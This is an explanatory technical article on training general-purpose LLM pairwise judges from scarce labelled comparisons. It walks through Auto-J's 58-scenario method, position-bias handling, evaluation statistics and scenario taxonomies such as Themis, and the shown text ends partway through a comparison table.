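# Training general-purpose language model judges from limited pairwise data

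## What is a language model judge, and why train one?

A language model judge is a language model that evaluates other models' responses. Most commonly, it receives a request and two candidate responses and decides which response is better. Developers use judges to compare models, to supply the reward signal when they train a new model, and to pick the best of several candidate answers. Any capable chat model can serve as a prompted judge if its prompt contains evaluation instructions. A trained judge is a model that developers have fine-tuned, or trained further, on examples of judging.

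A general-purpose judge has to work across many kinds of request, from email writing to code repair, and each kind has its own standards of quality. The judge learns from pairs of responses in which the better one is labeled. These pairs are expensive, and most builders have few of them relative to the variety of requests the judge will handle.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, write the pairwise judge as a function:

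(Q, R₁, R₂) → (C, V)

Here Q is the request, R₁ and R₂ are the two responses, C is a critique (an explanation, which some judges omit) and V is the verdict. Each training or test example is a comparison, which consists of Q, R₁, R₂ and a label that gives the right verdict. Some datasets also allow a tie.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two responses about Schrödinger's cat. One correctly explains that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. The other wrongly attributes the effect to quantum entanglement and adds a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. A good critique would point out the confusion, and the verdict would go to the first response. The better response is also correct here, but a label does not guarantee that. Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred response only has to be better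 than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

### Two alternatives to the pairwise judge

In single-response grading, the judge sees one response and gives it a score, for instance from 1 to 10. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off between grading and pairwise comparison. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so comparing every pair of ten models takes 45 judgments per request, while grading each model's response takes only ten. But grades can miss small differences between two responses, and they tend to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

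The two formats often give the same result. Zheng and colleagues converted GPT-4's grades into pairwise results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and compared them with GPT-4's pairwise verdicts. On first-turn answers, the two matched in 97% of cases where neither gave a tie, and in 70% when ties were included.

A scalar reward model also scores one response at a time, but it writes no text. Its builders usually take a language model and add a small output layer that produces a single number. They train it on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability. If the responses have scores a and b, the probability that the first is the preferred one is:

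exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. In the Schrödinger example, the reward model that Liu and colleagues tested gave 4.48 to the correct response and 4.66 to the longer wrong one. The formula puts the probability that the correct response is preferred at 1 / (1 + exp(0.18)), or about 45.5%, so the model narrowly favors the wrong response.

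Training raises the score of the labelled winner relative to that of the other response. The loss on each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the labelled winner. In this example the loss is 0.79, and it would fall to 0.13 if the correct response scored two points higher than the other.

A scalar reward model scores each of the two responses separately, so their order cannot affect its choice, but it gives no reason for that choice. A pairwise judge takes both responses in one prompt. It can compare them point by point and explain its verdict, but their order often influences the result.

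### How researchers test judges

The oldest test of a language model judge is how often it agrees with human labels. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes on MT-Bench answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with the voters 85% of the time on first-turn answers, and the voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

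These pairs of numbers look very different, but they also have different chance levels. Random choice gives 50% with two options and 33% when a tie is a third option. The two levels are easy to confuse. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) cites the 63% figure beside a chance level of 50% instead of 33%, which makes the human voters look less reliable than they were.

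Agreement also depends on how hard the pairs are. In the same MT-Bench data, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in quality between the two models widened. A judge's high average agreement may therefore be due mainly to easy pairs.

Judges can also show position bias, a tendency to prefer a response because of where it appears in the prompt. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues sampled two similar answers to each question from GPT-3.5 and had judges compare them in both orders. GPT-4 reached the same verdict in both orders in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in only 23.8%. The test was hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart, but it showed that a verdict from a single comparison could depend partly on the order of the answers.

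The usual remedy for position bias is to measure consistent accuracy. The judge evaluates each comparison twice, with the responses swapped the second time, and is scored correct only if both verdicts are right. This lowers scores and changes the chance level. If a judge is right with probability p in each order, its consistent accuracy can be anywhere from max(0, 2p − 1) to p, depending on how much its errors in the two orders overlap. A judge with 80% accuracy in each order could score anywhere from 60% to 80%.

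For a judge with no ability at all, p is 50%, and the result depends on how it guesses:

- A judge that always picks the first response scores 0%.
- A judge that flips a coin for each order scores 25%.
- A judge that sticks to one arbitrary choice whatever the order scores 50%.

Flipping coins gives a consistent accuracy of 25%, so readers who assume that chance is 50% can misread published scores. Singh and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with no judge training, had a consistent accuracy of 30.79% on mathematics comparisons whose responses came from weaker models. That is poor, but slightly above chance.

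Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) also evaluate judges with the responses in both orders in *JudgeBench*, but they describe 50% as the random baseline. That figure is right for the scalar reward models in their study, because swapping the responses doesn't change a reward model's scores. A judge and a reward model with the same score in that study have therefore not beaten chance by the same amount.

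Four benchmarks recur in research on trained judges:

- RewardBench, by Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, contains 2,985 requests in chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, each with a preferred and a rejected response.
- RM-Bench contains 1,327 requests in chat, safety, mathematics and code, with a right and a wrong response that each come in three styles, from terse to long and heavily formatted.
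- JudgeBench contains 350 pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, each with one objectively correct and one incorrect response from the same model.
- LLMBar, the benchmark of Zeng and colleagues, contains 419 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other departs from it, often with a more attractive surface.

All four mostly test cases where one answer is better for a reason that someone can check, such as a bug or a factual error. They are less informative about taste, such as which of two competent poems a reader would prefer. They do expose judges that rely on appearance. With a plain prompt, the 2023 version of GPT-4 was right on 93.5% of the LLMBar pairs from ordinary datasets, but on only 73.1% of the pairs that Zeng and colleagues built to mislead judges.

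### How a judge learns from comparisons

Developers use three main training methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the judge learns to reproduce example outputs. These usually come from a stronger model, called a teacher model, that writes critiques and verdicts for the training comparisons. Developers can keep only the outputs whose verdicts match the labels.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses the discarded outputs. Each training example pairs an output that has the right verdict with one that has the wrong verdict, and training makes the first more likely relative to the second. Reinforcement learning needs no teacher critiques. The judge writes its own critique and verdict, and training rewards it when the verdict matches the label.

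All three methods start from comparisons that have trustworthy labels. They differ in how much additional text they need and how much information they extract from each label.

### Why researchers began to train judges

In 2023 the obvious judge was GPT-4 with a suitable prompt, and researchers trained the first judges in response to its drawbacks. Zeng and colleagues put the price of GPT-4 at thirty times that of ChatGPT, and also cited delays and privacy as problems with commercial models. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *PandaLM*, objected that providers did not disclose how their models changed, so researchers could not be sure of reproducing an evaluation later. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, likewise complained of "volatile API model transitions". A model run on one's own hardware avoids these problems, since its weights don't change and no data goes to an outside provider.

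PandaLM was among the earliest of these judges. Wang and colleagues wanted to find the best training settings for chat models, which requires many rounds of comparison and would be expensive with a judge that charges per use. They took requests from an existing instruction dataset, generated responses with five models of about 7 billion parameters each, and had GPT-3.5 give verdicts and reasons. They then removed items where GPT-3.5 changed its verdict when the order of the two responses was swapped, which left 300,000 training items.

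JudgeLM followed in October 2023. It used GPT-4 as the teacher and 100,000 training items to train models of 7 to 33 billion parameters. The smallest model could judge 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight data-centre GPUs.

These projects made judging cheap to run, but they still relied on commercial models for labels. Zhu and colleagues report agreement above 90% with GPT-4 and compare it with a maximum of 82% between humans on MT-Bench. The two figures measure different things. The first shows how closely the trained judge matches GPT-4, its teacher, and a judge that matched perfectly would repeat GPT-4's mistakes.

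The original reasons for training a judge have also weakened. Lambert now considers it generally unnecessary to train your own, because the leading models are already trained extensively for the task, but makes an exception for work that involves a lot of private information.

### Why labelled comparisons are scarce

Human labels are the main alternative to copying a teacher, but they are slow and expensive to collect. Lambert estimates that one human comparison in 2026 costs about a dollar or more, and sometimes over ten dollars, while a label from a model costs less than a cent. At those rates, human labels for a dataset the size of PandaLM's would cost between $300,000 and $3 million. Even well-funded buyers face delays. A small contract with a data vendor, worth around $500,000, typically runs for six weeks, and buyers often have to discard much of the early data. They also have to book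 annotators for mathematics and programming weeks ahead.

Tan and colleagues argue that crowdworkers under time pressure cannot reliably check a difficult proof or a piece of code, and may favour the response that is longer or sounds more plausible. Judging such responses requires either specialists or an automatic check, such as a known answer or a test suite. Many kinds of request, including most writing tasks, cannot be checked automatically.

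Annotators also disagree, which, according to Lambert and colleagues, limits accuracy on several older preference datasets to between 60% and 70%, however good the model. Builders can raise the quality of the labels, but they end up with fewer of them. Wang and colleagues had three people label each item in PandaLM's test set and dropped those with serious disagreement, which cut the set from 2,500 items to 1,000. Zeng and colleagues reached 94% agreement between experts on LLMBar, but only after examining every pair themselves and rewriting or discarding those without a clear winner.

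"Limited" data here means anything from tens of labelled comparisons to a few tens of thousands. That range includes Auto-J, a 2023 judge trained on 3,436 comparisons, but not JudgeLM, PandaLM or collections of millions of comparisons. The count covers only the comparisons used to train the judge, not the vast amount of text from which the underlying model has already learned language, facts and code. Without that earlier training, a few thousand comparisons would be far too few.

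## How was one judge trained for 58 scenarios on 3,436 comparisons?

In *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a judge called Auto-J on 3,436 comparisons and 960 graded single responses, spread over 58 scenarios. PandaLM and JudgeLM each learned from at least 100,000 training items. Auto-J started as Llama-2-13B-chat, an open chat model with 13 billion parameters, and GPT-4, the teacher model, wrote a detailed critique for each item in its training data.

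### Scenarios and criteria

Li and colleagues sorted their 58 scenarios into eight groups: summarization, exam questions, code, creative writing, functional writing, rewriting, general communication, and language-processing tasks such as translation and keyword extraction. Summarization has three scenarios, while general communication has twelve. One of the 58 scenarios covers requests that fit none of the others.

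They then wrote 332 criteria by hand, each a short description. A request for a plan, for example, has twelve. Four concern content (clarity, feasibility, creativity and thoroughness), two concern format (structure and layout), and six are basic criteria that many scenarios share, such as accuracy and following every instruction. The feasibility criterion calls for realistic steps that take account of resources and constraints.

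The project's code repository, GAIR-NLP's *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (2023), also contains a numerical weight for each criterion, with a note that the researchers abandoned them. GPT-4 therefore had to weigh the criteria itself in each comparison.

### From public votes to training data

The comparisons came from public datasets in which people had already chosen between two responses. Li and colleagues kept only English requests and only the first turn of each conversation. About four fifths of the final set, 2,801 comparisons, came from the Chatbot Arena data of Zheng and colleagues, in which users put their own requests to two models and voted on the answers.

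These requests had no scenario labels, so Li and colleagues trained a classifier to assign them. They collected about ten example requests per scenario with ChatGPT's help, trained a first classifier on these, and ran it on real requests. They then checked up to 50 requests per scenario by hand and retrained the classifier on the corrected data. The final version chose the right scenario for 72.6% of test requests.

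At that error rate, GPT-4 would have received the wrong scenario's criteria for about a quarter of the requests. These errors probably did less harm than that figure suggests, because the scenarios' basic criteria overlap and GPT-4 was prompted to ignore any criteria that did not suit the request.

For each comparison, GPT-4 received the scenario's criteria, the request and the two responses, but not the human label. The prompt asked it to do three things:

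- name only the criteria on which the two responses clearly differed;
- add any other factors that mattered for this particular request;
- give a verdict, which could be a tie.

For exam questions, GPT-4 first had to work out its own answer. Li and colleagues then discarded any comparison where GPT-4's verdict differed from the human label. They converted the remaining critiques to a fixed format, a list of factors followed by the verdict.

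They continued in each scenario until they had 100 comparisons or ran out of data. The published counts show how unevenly the result covers the 58 scenarios:

| Comparisons per scenario | Scenarios | Total comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (the cap) | 22 | 2,200 |
| 20 to 99 | 17 | 967 |
| 1 to 19 | 18 | 169 |

These counts omit one scenario, biography writing, and add up to 3,336, which is 100 short of the stated total. Brainstorming and chitchat reached the cap. News articles had three comparisons and code simplification had one.

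### How GPT-4 graded single responses

Auto-J can also grade a single response. To train it for this, Li and colleagues picked 960 responses from Chatbot Arena, balanced across scenarios. Their method for comparisons worked badly here because GPT-4 stuck too closely to the criteria when given them. So they had GPT-4 write two critiques of each response, one with the criteria and one without. GPT-4 then merged the two and added a grade from 1 to 10.

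One request was for a five-day trip plan for France, but the response covered only four days. Both critiques mentioned the missing day. The short critique, written without criteria, added that a trip from Paris to the Côte d'Azur would use up much of the fourth day. The longer one, written with criteria, also faulted the plan for having no budget, timetable or lesser-known sights. The merged critique included all these points and rated the response 5.

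The 960 items had no human grades, so Li and colleagues could not filter them as they had filtered the comparisons. GPT-4's grades are low, with only 34 of the 960 at 7 or above. The prompt for the critiques asked GPT-4 only for shortcomings, which probably lowered the grades.

### Learning the criteria from the outputs

Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 the criteria when it wrote its critiques of the comparisons, but Auto-J's input never includes them. When they added the criteria to the judge's input in early experiments, the resulting models performed poorly and often just paraphrased the criteria.

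Li and colleagues give no scores for these early models, but the failure has a plausible explanation. SFT trains the judge to predict each word of GPT-4's critique, and a critique of a travel plan will often contain words such as "feasibility" and "layout". If those words are also in the input, the model can predict part of the critique by copying them, without examining the two responses closely.

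The solution was to delete the criteria from the input and leave the critiques unchanged. Let x be the request with its two responses, c the criteria, and y GPT-4's critique and verdict. GPT-4 produced y from c and x together. Auto-J's training minimizes

−log p(y | x)

which is the loss for predicting y from x alone. To predict that a critique of an email will discuss purpose and tone, the model has to recognize that the request is for an email and learn what critiques of emails usually discuss. Li and colleagues compare this to context distillation, an earlier technique that trains a model to act as if it still had an instruction that is no longer in its input.

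A user of Auto-J therefore needs neither the classifier nor the criteria, but the input format also has no place for users to add their own criteria. Auto-J can learn a criterion only if GPT-4 mentioned it in some critique. GPT-4 had 100 comparisons in which to mention criteria for planning, but only one comparison and twelve graded responses for code simplification, so Auto-J's standards for code simplification must come mostly from related scenarios.

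### Swapping the order of the responses

To reduce position bias, Li and colleagues added a copy of every comparison with the two responses in the opposite order. They also swapped the names "Response 1" and "Response 2" in the copy's critique and verdict. For example, if Response 2 wins the original comparison for its friendlier tone, Response 1 wins the copy for the same reason.

The labels were balanced before this step, with 1,594 wins for the first response, 1,596 for the second and 246 ties. But a model can still memorize that the second response wins a particular comparison. With both copies in the data, the model can get both right only by linking the verdict to the content of the responses.

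Zhu and colleagues used the same augmentation for JudgeLM and contrasted it with judging every comparison twice and declaring a tie when the verdicts conflict. Judging twice doubles the computation and leaves the judge as biased as before, while augmentation is meant to reduce the judge's bias.

Li and colleagues did not report a version of Auto-J trained without the swapped copies, so it is unknown how much the copies helped. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) found that swapping raised another judge's accuracy on all their benchmarks but did not significantly improve agreement between the two orders. Their dataset was much larger, at 268,000 human preferences, so the effect on a small set could differ.

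Position bias is still a problem for some recent prompted judges. In a test on summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order of the responses in 908 comparisons. In 794 of them, it chose whichever response came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such comparisons.

The swapped copies also explain the reported length of training. They double the comparisons to 6,872. Li and colleagues also duplicated the single-response items to keep the balance between the two formats, which brings those to 1,920 and the total to 8,792. With 64 items per batch, five passes through the data take about 687 steps, close to the 675 that Li and colleagues report. Without the copies, five passes would take only about 343 steps, so the training data clearly included the copies.

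The remaining gap disappears if the run used only the 3,336 comparisons in the published scenario counts. That would give 8,592 items, which makes 135 batches per pass after rounding up, and exactly 675 steps. This may be a coincidence, and the difference is too small to matter for the results.

### An example: the Thanksgiving email

In one test example, the user requests an email telling their family about flights booked for Thanksgiving, arriving on November 22 and leaving on the 30th. The first response is excited and full of exclamation marks. It hints at "a few surprises" and says an itinerary is attached, although the user mentioned neither. The second response is calmer and gives the dates with their weekdays, asks what to bring and offers to help with meals or activities. The human label marks the second response as better.

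Auto-J also chose the second response. Its critique lists five factors: purpose, tone, body, personalization and information richness. "Purpose" is one of the criteria Li and colleagues wrote for emails, and "information richness" is one of the basic criteria. Neither was in Auto-J's input, so the judge was applying criteria it had learned only from GPT-4's critiques.

The critique is weaker than the verdict. It describes the first email as more formal and serious, which is hard to reconcile with the email's opening, "Exciting News". It also repeats the observation that the second email asks about meals and activities under four of the five headings, so a reader who counted the factors would think the case stronger than it is.

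GPT-4 also chose the second email, while ChatGPT, PandaLM and three open chat models chose the first. ChatGPT praised the surprises and the attached itinerary, the two details that the first response had made up. Li and colleagues selected this example to illustrate their judge's strengths, so it is not evidence of how often Auto-J does better than ChatGPT.

### Results on 1,392 comparisons

The test set has 24 comparisons for each of the 58 scenarios, or 1,392 in total. Li and colleagues drew them from the same public datasets as the training data and excluded any used for training. Where a scenario had too few, they took requests from other collections, generated new pairs of responses and labelled them by hand.

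The table gives each judge's consistent accuracy, with ties allowed, from the December 2023 version of the paper. The last column is the first figure divided by the second, and shows how often a judge matched the human label when its verdict did not depend on the order of the two responses.

| Judge | Consistent accuracy | Same verdict in both orders | Correct when consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62.3% | 85.9% | 73% |
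| Auto-J | 55.0% | 83.4% | 66% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 46.1% | 69.9% | 66% |
| ChatGPT | 42.7% | 62.4% | 68% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29.8% | 48.6% | 61% |

Auto-J scored 25 points higher than Llama-2-13B-chat, the model it started from, and 12 points higher than ChatGPT. Most of the gain over Llama-2-13B-chat came from more consistent verdicts. If that model had become as consistent as Auto-J and still been right in 61% of its consistent verdicts, it would have scored 51%. ChatGPT's consistent verdicts were right slightly more often than Auto-J's, but this doesn't show that ChatGPT is the better judge on the same comparisons, because a judge that is inconsistent on hard comparisons gives consistent verdicts mainly on easy ones.

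Auto-J's consistency also held up elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues measured 84.3% on their own test set.

People labelled 373 of the test comparisons, or 26.8%, as ties. A judge that always answered "tie" would therefore score 26.8%, only three points below Llama-2-13B-chat, and one that never did could score at most 73.2%. The GPT-4 score comes from a general evaluation prompt without the scenario criteria, so it does not measure how well GPT-4 judged when it wrote the training data.

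The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n comparisons is √(p(1 − p)/n). For Auto-J's overall score it is 1.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 52% to 58%. GPT-4's and ChatGPT's scores are well outside this range. For a single scenario with 24 comparisons, the standard error is about 10 points. A judge that scores 55% on emails could have a true accuracy anywhere from 35% to 75%. The test is large enough to support a claim about the average over 58 scenarios, but too small to show that Auto-J works in each of them.

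Even the eight groups are small. In the table from Li and colleagues, ChatGPT scores 40.3% on exam questions and Auto-J 38.9%, a difference of one comparison out of 72, although they write that Auto-J does significantly better than every judge except GPT-4 in every group.

There are also two published figures for Auto-J's overall score. The December 2023 version of *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* gives 55.0% in its main table but 54.8% in its text on ablations (experiments that remove or change one part of a system). The version published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, gives 54.8% in both places (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024). The higher figure corresponds to 765 correct verdicts and the lower to 763.

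The group scores differ much more between the two versions. On code, Auto-J scores 47.5% in the December version and 59.2% in the conference version, a difference of 14 comparisons out of 120. Li and colleagues do not explain the change, so claims about Auto-J's strength in particular groups are unreliable.

Li and colleagues also do not report how often two people agree on these comparisons, so it is hard to tell how much room for improvement is left above 55%. The human agreement figures from MT-Bench cannot be used instead, because they come from different comparisons. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) shows that the choice of human baseline can change the conclusion for judges of software-related tasks. On code readability, the model Mistral Large fell behind human raters once the study used a matched baseline, with agreement of 0.28 against 0.40, although this gap was not statistically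 significant.

### What the critiques contributed

Li and colleagues trained two variants on the same comparisons. One gave a verdict without a critique and scored 55.0%. The other, a scalar reward model, scored 54.5%. Both scores are within sampling error of Auto-J's.

Critiques therefore did not improve the accuracy of Auto-J's pairwise verdicts, but, as Li and colleagues conclude, they did not reduce it either. All three models learned from comparisons that had passed the GPT-4 filter, so the variants still benefited from GPT-4's data selection.

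Scalar reward models from other groups also came close. GAIR-NLP lists four with scores between 51.1% and 54.3%. These models need a rule for ties, such as calling a tie when the two responses' scores differ by less than a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold that gave each model its best result, which probably inflates these percentages a little.

The critiques are useful mainly as explanations. Li and colleagues had four graduate students compare critiques of 232 single responses. They preferred Auto-J's critique to GPT-4's in 107 cases and GPT-4's in 84, with 41 ties, a gap that could be chance. Their preference for Auto-J's critiques over ChatGPT's was clearer, at 117 to 43.

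Auto-J's grades also correlated better with GPT-4's than the scalar reward model's scores did (0.57 against 0.39), partly because Auto-J had learned its grading from GPT-4. But when each model picked the best of 32 candidate responses, GPT-4 gave their choices almost the same average grade.

A judge that is often wrong on single comparisons can still rank whole models well if its errors average out. Li and colleagues averaged Auto-J's grades for each of 53 open models on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with GPT-4's. However, this test too used GPT-4 as the standard.

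Several parts of the method have no ablation. Li and colleagues did not compare Auto-J with a judge trained on the same number of comparisons from fewer scenarios, or with one trained on critiques that GPT-4 wrote without criteria. The results therefore show that the method works as a whole, but not how much the 58 scenarios or the 332 criteria contributed.

### Scenarios left out of training

The main test's data cover the same scenarios as the training data and come largely from the same datasets, so the test doesn't measure how Auto-J performs on unseen scenarios. To examine this, Li and colleagues retrained Auto-J twice in an appendix to the conference version, each time leaving out some of the scenarios, and compared each retrained judge with the full judge on the omitted scenarios.

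| Scenarios left out | Test comparisons | Full Auto-J | Retrained without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random scenario from each group (8) | 192 | 56.8% | 55.7% |
| All language-processing tasks (11) | 264 | 57.6% | 54.9% |

"Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment" concludes that Auto-J generalizes well to unseen scenarios. The drops are only two and seven comparisons, both within sampling error, but a test of this size could easily miss a real loss of five points.

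The left-out scenarios were also partly familiar to the retrained judges. In the first experiment, each was closely related to others in the training data. For example, a judge that had never trained on one kind of code request had still trained on four others. Because the classifier made errors, some requests from the left-out scenarios had probably stayed in the training data under another name. The responses also came from the same kinds of chat model throughout. The appendix is therefore good evidence that Auto-J can handle scenarios missing from its training data, but weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar kinds of work.

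### What the GPT-4 filter removed

Li and colleagues do not report how many comparisons they discarded because GPT-4 disagreed with the human label, but its test results allow a rough estimate. GPT-4 matched the label in both orders of the two responses in 62.3% of cases and changed its verdict with the order in 14.1%, so its average accuracy in a single order was between 62% and 69%. If it did about as well on the training pool, the filter removed around a third of the comparisons.

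Some of the discarded labels were surely mistakes, since a Chatbot Arena label is one user's vote. But the filter used human labels only to remove GPT-4's verdicts, not to correct them, so it also discarded the comparisons that people had judged correctly and GPT-4 had not. Auto-J could have learned from those comparisons to judge better than GPT-4.

The filter probably helps explain why ties make up only 7% of the training comparisons but 27% of the test. GPT-4 seldom labels a comparison a tie. In Li and colleagues' comparisons of critiques, it did so in at most 3% of cases against each rival model, while people did so in 12% to 35%. A comparison that people had labelled a tie therefore had little chance of passing the filter. Differences in the mix of sources may also have contributed.

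The filter may also have affected the test set. Li and colleagues say they took test items from the comparisons they had not used for training. In a scenario that never reached the cap of 100, most of the remaining comparisons would be ones where GPT-4 had disagreed with the label. This would lower the scores of GPT-4 and probably also of its student, Auto-J.

Two 2026 papers tested whether such filters favor easy comparisons, though both filtered by agreement between model judges instead of agreement with a human label. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), on grammar correction, describes a filter that kept a pair only if three model judges agreed. Human annotators agreed with each other more often on the pairs the filter kept than on those it discarded. When the annotators reached a consensus, the model label matched it for 77.4% of the kept pairs and 57.9% of the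 discarded ones.

*PADMÉ* (2026), on evaluators of AI agents, reports a different result. Filtering raised agreement on the labels, but the annotators were not significantly more confident about the remaining pairs. Their average confidence was 1.51 on a scale from 0 to 2, so the filtered set still contained judgment calls. In at least some settings, filtering by agreement can improve labels without leaving only easy cases.

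Whether that is a good trade depends on why people disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the causes of disagreement in human-labelled preference data into ten categories. They found that most disagreements came from factors such as unclear requests and differing tastes in style, rather than simple noise. If the same is true of the comparisons that Li and colleagues discarded, Auto-J lost many examples of requests on which reasonable people differ, and so lost much of its chance to learn when a tie is the right verdict.

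## How are the scenarios chosen?

Requests to a chat model don't fall into natural categories, so a judge's builders have to make up their own list of scenarios the judge must cover, called a scenario taxonomy. Li and colleagues chose 58 scenarios for Auto-J. Other teams chose 50 or 10, and some divided the work differently.

### What to divide by

*EasyJudge* (Li and Sun, 2024) most closely resembles Auto-J. It sorts requests into 50 scenarios in nine groups, such as code tasks, role-play and information extraction. Each scenario has 8 to 10 criteria. The paper gives the number of distinct criteria as 139 in one place and 134 in another. By either count, each criterion appears in three or four scenarios on average.

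Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Autoraters*, started from the data that earlier researchers had published. For a judge called FLAMe, they collected 5.3 million human judgments and grouped them in two ways:

- by capability: general quality, factuality, mathematics, code and safety;
- by evaluation format: comparison, single-response grading, classification (for example, whether an article supports a summary) and free-text evaluation.

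FLAMe counts each question about each dataset as a separate task, so its 102 training tasks don't necessarily cover a wider range than 58 scenarios. For example, HelpSteer can supply five tasks because people rated its responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The same question about two datasets also counts as two tasks.

In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) chose scenarios for the judge FARE by combining five evaluation tasks with domains such as mathematics, code and tool use. They found that most comparisons in the existing data were about chat and that few items involved checking whether a single answer was correct, so they generated data to fill both gaps. A list of user requests would not have revealed the second gap, because checking a single answer is an evaluation format that can apply to many kinds of request.

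A judge can also work without a fixed list. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write up to five "key features" of a good response for each request, then grade each response by how many it had. Such criteria fit the request closely, but they require an extra model call each time, and builders cannot easily count how much training data they have for each criterion.

Prompted judges can use a very short list of scenarios. *J-Zero* (2026) prompts its judge to sort each request into mathematics, code, explanation, advice, writing or "other", and gives the main criteria for each domain. For code, the judge first checks whether the program meets the request, and for advice, it prefers specific guidance to generic text.

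### How Themis arrived at ten scenarios

Hu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model*, describe the design of Themis, a judge with 14 billion parameters that Alibaba Cloud offers as a service. They drew up its scenarios in four steps:

1. The researchers drafted a list of common uses, with a name and description for each.
2. An advanced model, such as GPT-4, suggested changes.
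3. The same model wrote a revised list from the draft and its own suggestions.
4. The researchers settled on ten scenarios, down from an initial 15.

Three of the ten scenarios cover questions (closed questions with a standard answer, open questions, and mathematics). Three cover writing (creative writing, informative and professional writing, and rewriting). The other four are translation, reading comprehension and extraction, role-play, and programming.

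The criteria were produced in the same way, then edited by humans. Each scenario has seven to nine criteria, listed in order of importance. The total of 81 includes repeats, such as "Accuracy", which appears in seven of the ten lists and is counted each time.

A criterion such as accuracy can mean different things in different scenarios. An accurate answer to a closed question agrees with known facts, while an accurate answer in reading comprehension agrees with the supplied text, even if the text is wrong or out of date. Creative writing has no accuracy criterion, and its list begins with originality. A judge given one general list of criteria would have to infer these differences.

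To justify their design, Hu and colleagues compared Themis's ten scenarios with the 12 use cases that Meta used to evaluate its Llama 3 models. The scenarios cover every use case except classification. Since the two lists are independent, the overlap suggests that the ten scenarios include most common uses. It does not show that ten scenarios are better than 15, and the paper has no experiment with a judge trained on all 15.

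Some boundaries between scenarios are also unclear. Themis's definition of creative writing includes brainstorming, but the comparison with Llama 3 places brainstorming under open questions. Summarization appears in the definitions of both rewriting and reading comprehension.

### What a wrong classification does

Unlike Auto-J, Themis needs a scenario classifier every time it judges, because its input includes the scenario's criteria. Hu and colleagues labelled 18,874 requests by hand and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to choose among the ten scenarios. If none fits, the model can answer "default".

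The classifier chose the right scenario for 93.1% of 683 real requests from AlignBench, a Chinese test set. Auto-J's classifier reached 72.6%, but it had to choose among 58 scenarios and was tested on different requests. AlignBench also doesn't test the full difficulty of the task. Closed questions account for 44% of its graded responses, and none of its requests are labelled as rewriting or programming, so it can't be used to measure how often the classifier recognizes those two kinds of request.

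Suppose a user asks for ideas for a birthday party. If this counts as an open question, the criteria for judging responses start with accuracy and relevance and don't include originality or creativity, so a judge that followed them strictly could prefer a dull set of ideas to an inventive one. The criteria for creative writing do include originality and creativity.

Themis's prompt limits the damage by telling the judge to pick out the criteria that matter for the request and add any that are missing. But it also presents the chosen scenario as a fact. Hu and colleagues report no test with deliberately wrong scenarios, so the size of the effect is unknown. At most, every misclassification would turn a correct verdict into a wrong one, which would lower accuracy by 6.9 percentage points at an error rate of 6.9%, and by 27.4 points at the error rate of Auto-J's classifier.

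### Writing requests for scarce scenarios

Public datasets contain many requests of some kinds and few of others, as Auto-J's uneven training data showed. Li and Sun began with 15,000 requests from public datasets, classified them by scenario, and had GPT-4 write more, ten at a time, for the scenarios with few requests.

Hu and colleagues generated requests for all ten scenarios with two methods. In the first, reference-based questioning, they gave GPT-4 a Wikipedia passage, a scenario's name and definition, and a few handwritten examples. They asked it to write five requests with answers, or to say if the passage did not suit the scenario. After a manual check, 9,900 requests in seven scenarios remained. The researchers trained a smaller model on these requests and used it to write more, one at a time.

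This worked poorly for mathematics, programming, and reading comprehension, so the researchers used role-playing quizzing for these subjects, in which a model plays someone who sets tests. In the programming version, the model plays a senior recruiter at a named company who needs ten questions on a given topic, at a given difficulty, for a given audience. The code should be 30 to 50 lines long. Changing these settings varies the requests.

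The two methods produced 21,974 requests, ranging from 923 for the open-question scenario to 3,651 for mathematics. Five models of different strengths answered them, and GPT-4 judged 500 comparisons per scenario. This fixed quota balanced the comparisons, even though the requests were still unevenly distributed.

Generated requests can fit a scenario without resembling what users ask for. A recruiter's interview question is complete and has a standard answer, while a real programming request may leave out the error message or half the code. Themis's results are consistent with this concern. In single-response grading, its agreement score with people was 0.582 on generated requests, close to GPT-4's 0.590, but on AlignBench's real requests it scored 0.559 and GPT-4 scored 0.595. The wider gap may have other causes, since the two tests also had different mixes of scenarios.

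### A few broad scenarios or many narrow ones

With a fixed budget, every added scenario takes comparisons away from the others. The three judges with scenario lists made different choices:

| Judge | Scenarios | Comparisons | Average per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
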